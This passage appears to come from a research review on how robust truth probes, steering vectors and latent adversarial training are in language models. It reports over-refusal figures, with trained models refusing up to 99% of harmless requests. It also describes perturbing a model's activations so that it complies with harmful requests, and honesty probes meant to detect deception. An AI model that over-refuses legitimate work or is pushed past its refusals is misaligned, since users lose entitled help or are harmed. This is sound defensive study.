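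For Llama 3.1 8B on simple factual statements, the AUC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less likely. The same happened with linear probes, small nonlinear networks and a method that asks the model whether the statement is true. It also happened on the other datasets and in most of the models. Restricting one dataset to questions the model answered correctly raised the AUC but did not make the decline less steep.

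Haller and colleagues' evidence for a decline is clearer than their estimates of its size. They summarize each decline with a standardized slope, but for the same model, dataset and type of probe they give −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. A fully standardized slope with one predictor cannot be below −1, so the two figures must use different scales. This makes it hard to interpret their finding that the 70-billion-parameter model declined fastest.

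Earlier researchers had found that fixed truth probes fail on negated statements. Haller and colleagues' retrained nonlinear probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals, so the information was still there and the fixed probes had failed to detect it. Translating the statements, by contrast, lowered the AUC sharply, although the models assigned the translated text no lower a probability.

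Two 2026 studies of fixed directions reached very different results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* describes an "honesty direction" in models trained on wrong answers. In five model designs, its AUC was at least 0.9997 on the kind of questions used to find it, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions.

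The direction may have failed because the questions were new, rather than because it is extremely sensitive to wording. Swapping words, restructuring sentences and translating them into another language and back all gave almost the same score. If wording were the cause, larger changes should do more damage. Testing the direction on the same held-out questions in their original wording would settle this.

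*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.926 for a probe that separates correct from incorrect answers, tested on new questions with reworded answers. The score was 7.2% below the result without rewording. But the templates only put a phrase such as "Simply put" before the unchanged answer, so a probe could pass this test and still fail on typos or translation.

### Why steering fails on some inputs

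Experimenters usually compute a steering vector as a contrastive direction, by averaging the differences in activations between pairs of texts, where one shows a behaviour and the other doesn't. They then multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the residual stream.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this recipe on the 2023 model Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions, one set per behaviour, each with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions. For each test question, they measured whether steering raised the score of the desired answer relative to the other.

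Steering helped on average, but on about a third of the questions it moved the model away from the desired answer. This share ranged from 3% for the easiest behaviour to 50% for the hardest. An average effect can therefore hide a vector that moves the model the wrong way on half of the inputs.

Agreement among the training differences predicted which behaviours were steerable. When the differences for a behaviour pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and backfired less often. A small example with two features and three training pairs shows why:

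| | Training differences | Average | Cosine of each difference with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | (3, 1), (3, 0), (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95, 1.00, 0.95 |
| Disagreeing | (4, 0), (1, 3), (−2, −3) | (1, 0) | 1.00, 0.32, −0.55 |

Suppose that the behaviour becomes more likely on each input when the activation moves along that input's own difference. Adding the first average moves the three activations along their differences by 2.85, 3.00 and 2.85, so the behaviour becomes more likely on every input. Adding the second moves them by 1.00, 0.32 and −0.55. The average movement is positive, at 0.26, but the behaviour becomes less likely on the third input. Tripling the steering strength would worsen this, changing −0.55 to −1.66.

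The length of the average also reveals disagreement. If N differences all have length one, and the average cosine between two different ones is c, the squared length of their average is:

1/N + (1 − 1/N)c

With 250 differences, the average is about 0.50 long if c is 0.25, but 0.06 if c is zero. For differences of length one, this length also equals their average cosine with the steering vector. Anyone can compute the length before steering the model.

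Braun and colleagues found that the readings along the steering vector also predicted how steerable a behaviour was. The readings of texts with and without the behaviour formed two tight, separate groups for steerable behaviours but overlapped for the others. A direction that was a poor probe for a behaviour was therefore also likely to be a poor steering vector for it.

They also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in instructions, examples and whether they included the answer. No kind was clearly best, even though cosines between vectors for the same behaviour were as low as 0.07. Different vectors can have the same effect if they share the part that later layers respond to. For example, (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of 0.04, but both change the output equally if it depends only on the first coordinate.

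In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer version of the work, Braun (2026) attributes the failures to applying a fixed shift to behaviours that no single direction represents well. The correlations fit this explanation, but they come from one old model and multiple-choice questions. They do not show that raising the agreement, for example by discarding training pairs that disagree, would produce a better vector. The new vector might work only on inputs like the remaining pairs.

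SAE features can also serve as steering vectors, but a feature that fires with a behaviour does not necessarily cause it. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) tried to make the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B write in JSON, a structured data format, without prompting it to. Steering with an averaged difference worked 97.6% of the time, while three SAE features that fired on requests for JSON worked 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time. SAE features were better than averaged differences at eliciting step-by-step arithmetic, so neither source is always better. The study did not test robustness.

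### Latent adversarial training

To adapt adversarial training to language models, researchers first perturbed the vectors that encode the tokens. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes the next step, latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the activations of a middle layer instead. If h is the activation and δ a perturbation of limited length, the training objective is:

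minimize over the weights: average over harmful requests of the maximum over δ of loss(h + δ, refusal)

This is the formula for adversarial training, with activations in place of pixels. Each round searches for a perturbation that makes the model comply with a harmful request, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the perturbation. The common targeted version searches for the perturbation that makes one particular harmful answer most likely. A separate loss on harmless requests usually keeps the model's other answers close to what they were.

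LAT works mainly by making the model less sensitive to perturbations of its activations. Suppose a model refuses while some score is above zero, the score starts at 4, and each unit of perturbation along a direction u lowers it by 2. A perturbation of length 3 brings the score to −2, and the model complies. If training halves the sensitivity along u, the same perturbation lowers the score only to 1, and the model still refuses. A perturbation of length 5 along u would still make the model comply, and so might a smaller one along a direction that the training never found. The protection therefore depends on whether real attacks change the activations in ways that the training covered.

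In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that targeted LAT covers too little because each round uses only one perturbation. Their version learns many directions at an early layer and chooses them for their effect at a later one. For each direction, they average the shift at the later layer over a batch of harmful requests and make it one column of a matrix. They maximize the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which favours shifts that are large and point in different directions. For example, two shifts of length one give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are parallel and 2 if they are at right angles. The method resembles MELBO and also needs no example of a harmful answer.

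They compared the methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using seven kinds of attack. The harm score below averages an automated grader's results across the seven attacks, and lower is better. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refuses.

| Model | Version | Harm score | Over-refusal | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
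| | Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
| | Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| | Target-free LAT | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

Both versions greatly reduce harmful answers. Targeted LAT lowers benchmark accuracy by 1.3 to 4.3 points, and the target-free version lowers it by 0.8 to 2.6. The increase in over-refusal is more serious, since even the better version roughly doubles the rate on Qwen and Llama and more than triples it on Mistral. Chen and colleagues also trained on other prompts from the benchmark they used to test over-refusal, so the rate could be higher on unfamiliar requests.

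Results for one code-based attack support the argument about coverage. On Qwen, targeted LAT lowered the attack's harm score from 23.3 to only 19.9, while the target-free version lowered it to 6.3. On Llama, this attack accounts for about two thirds of the target-free version's advantage.

In another test, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen with all 512 learned directions or with only the 64 most dissimilar ones. The two models were about equally robust, and both were more robust than a model trained with one targeted perturbation. They conclude that diversity matters more than the number of directions. The test doesn't fully establish this, because they didn't train a model with 64 random or 64 similar directions for comparison.

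Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, found much greater drawbacks to targeted LAT. The original Qwen3 8B refused 53% of a harder set of suspicious-looking but harmless requests, while a version trained with LAT refused 99%. Training also required 165,297 harmless prompts to preserve the model's general abilities, in addition to 4,947 harmful ones.

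Their alternative applies LAT to 66 statements about personality, such as "I insult people", and trains the model to disagree with them under perturbation. The training data contain no harmful requests. On Qwen3 8B, this training reduced the success rates of direct harmful requests and five kinds of attack to near zero, with little loss on standard benchmarks. On Llama 3 8B, it did about as well as ordinary LAT against the attacks but worse against direct requests.

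Merzouk and colleagues suggest that rejecting bad traits and avoiding harm share some structure inside the model, but they have not yet compared the two directions. A simpler possibility is that training a model to disagree makes it more inclined to refuse in general, and over-refusal did rise from 53% to 66%. Training on reversed or randomly shuffled answers could also bring harmful compliance close to zero, but it badly damaged the model's general abilities. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the model has become less able to answer anything.

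The tests were only partly adaptive, because Merzouk and colleagues ran two of the attacks directly against the defended model but did not design any attack around the personality training. They also tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

### Choosing directions by measured robustness

None of these studies measured the robustness of many candidate directions, kept the most robust and tested whether the selection helped. Li and colleagues suggest using their attacks to filter out fragile SAE features, but leave this to future work. Braun and colleagues' agreement measure predicts which behaviours are steerable, but they did not use it to choose among vectors. Chen and colleagues selected directions for diversity and used them to attack the model during training.

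Training for robustness has more support than selection, but the evidence is about the model's answers. Image classifiers trained against attacks often have features that transfer better to new tasks. The LAT results above measure refusals and general ability, so they don't show whether the same training would make a probe's readings more stable.

A direct test of selecting for stability would start with many directions for the same concept, all about equally accurate on unaltered text, so that selection could not favour stable but uninformative readings. The test would measure how far typos and synonyms shift each direction's reading, divide that shift by the reading's standard deviation, and keep the most stable quarter. It would then compare these directions with a random quarter of the candidates on translated and restructured text. For steering vectors, the test would select by agreement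 on the training pairs and count how often each vector has the opposite of its intended effect on new prompts.
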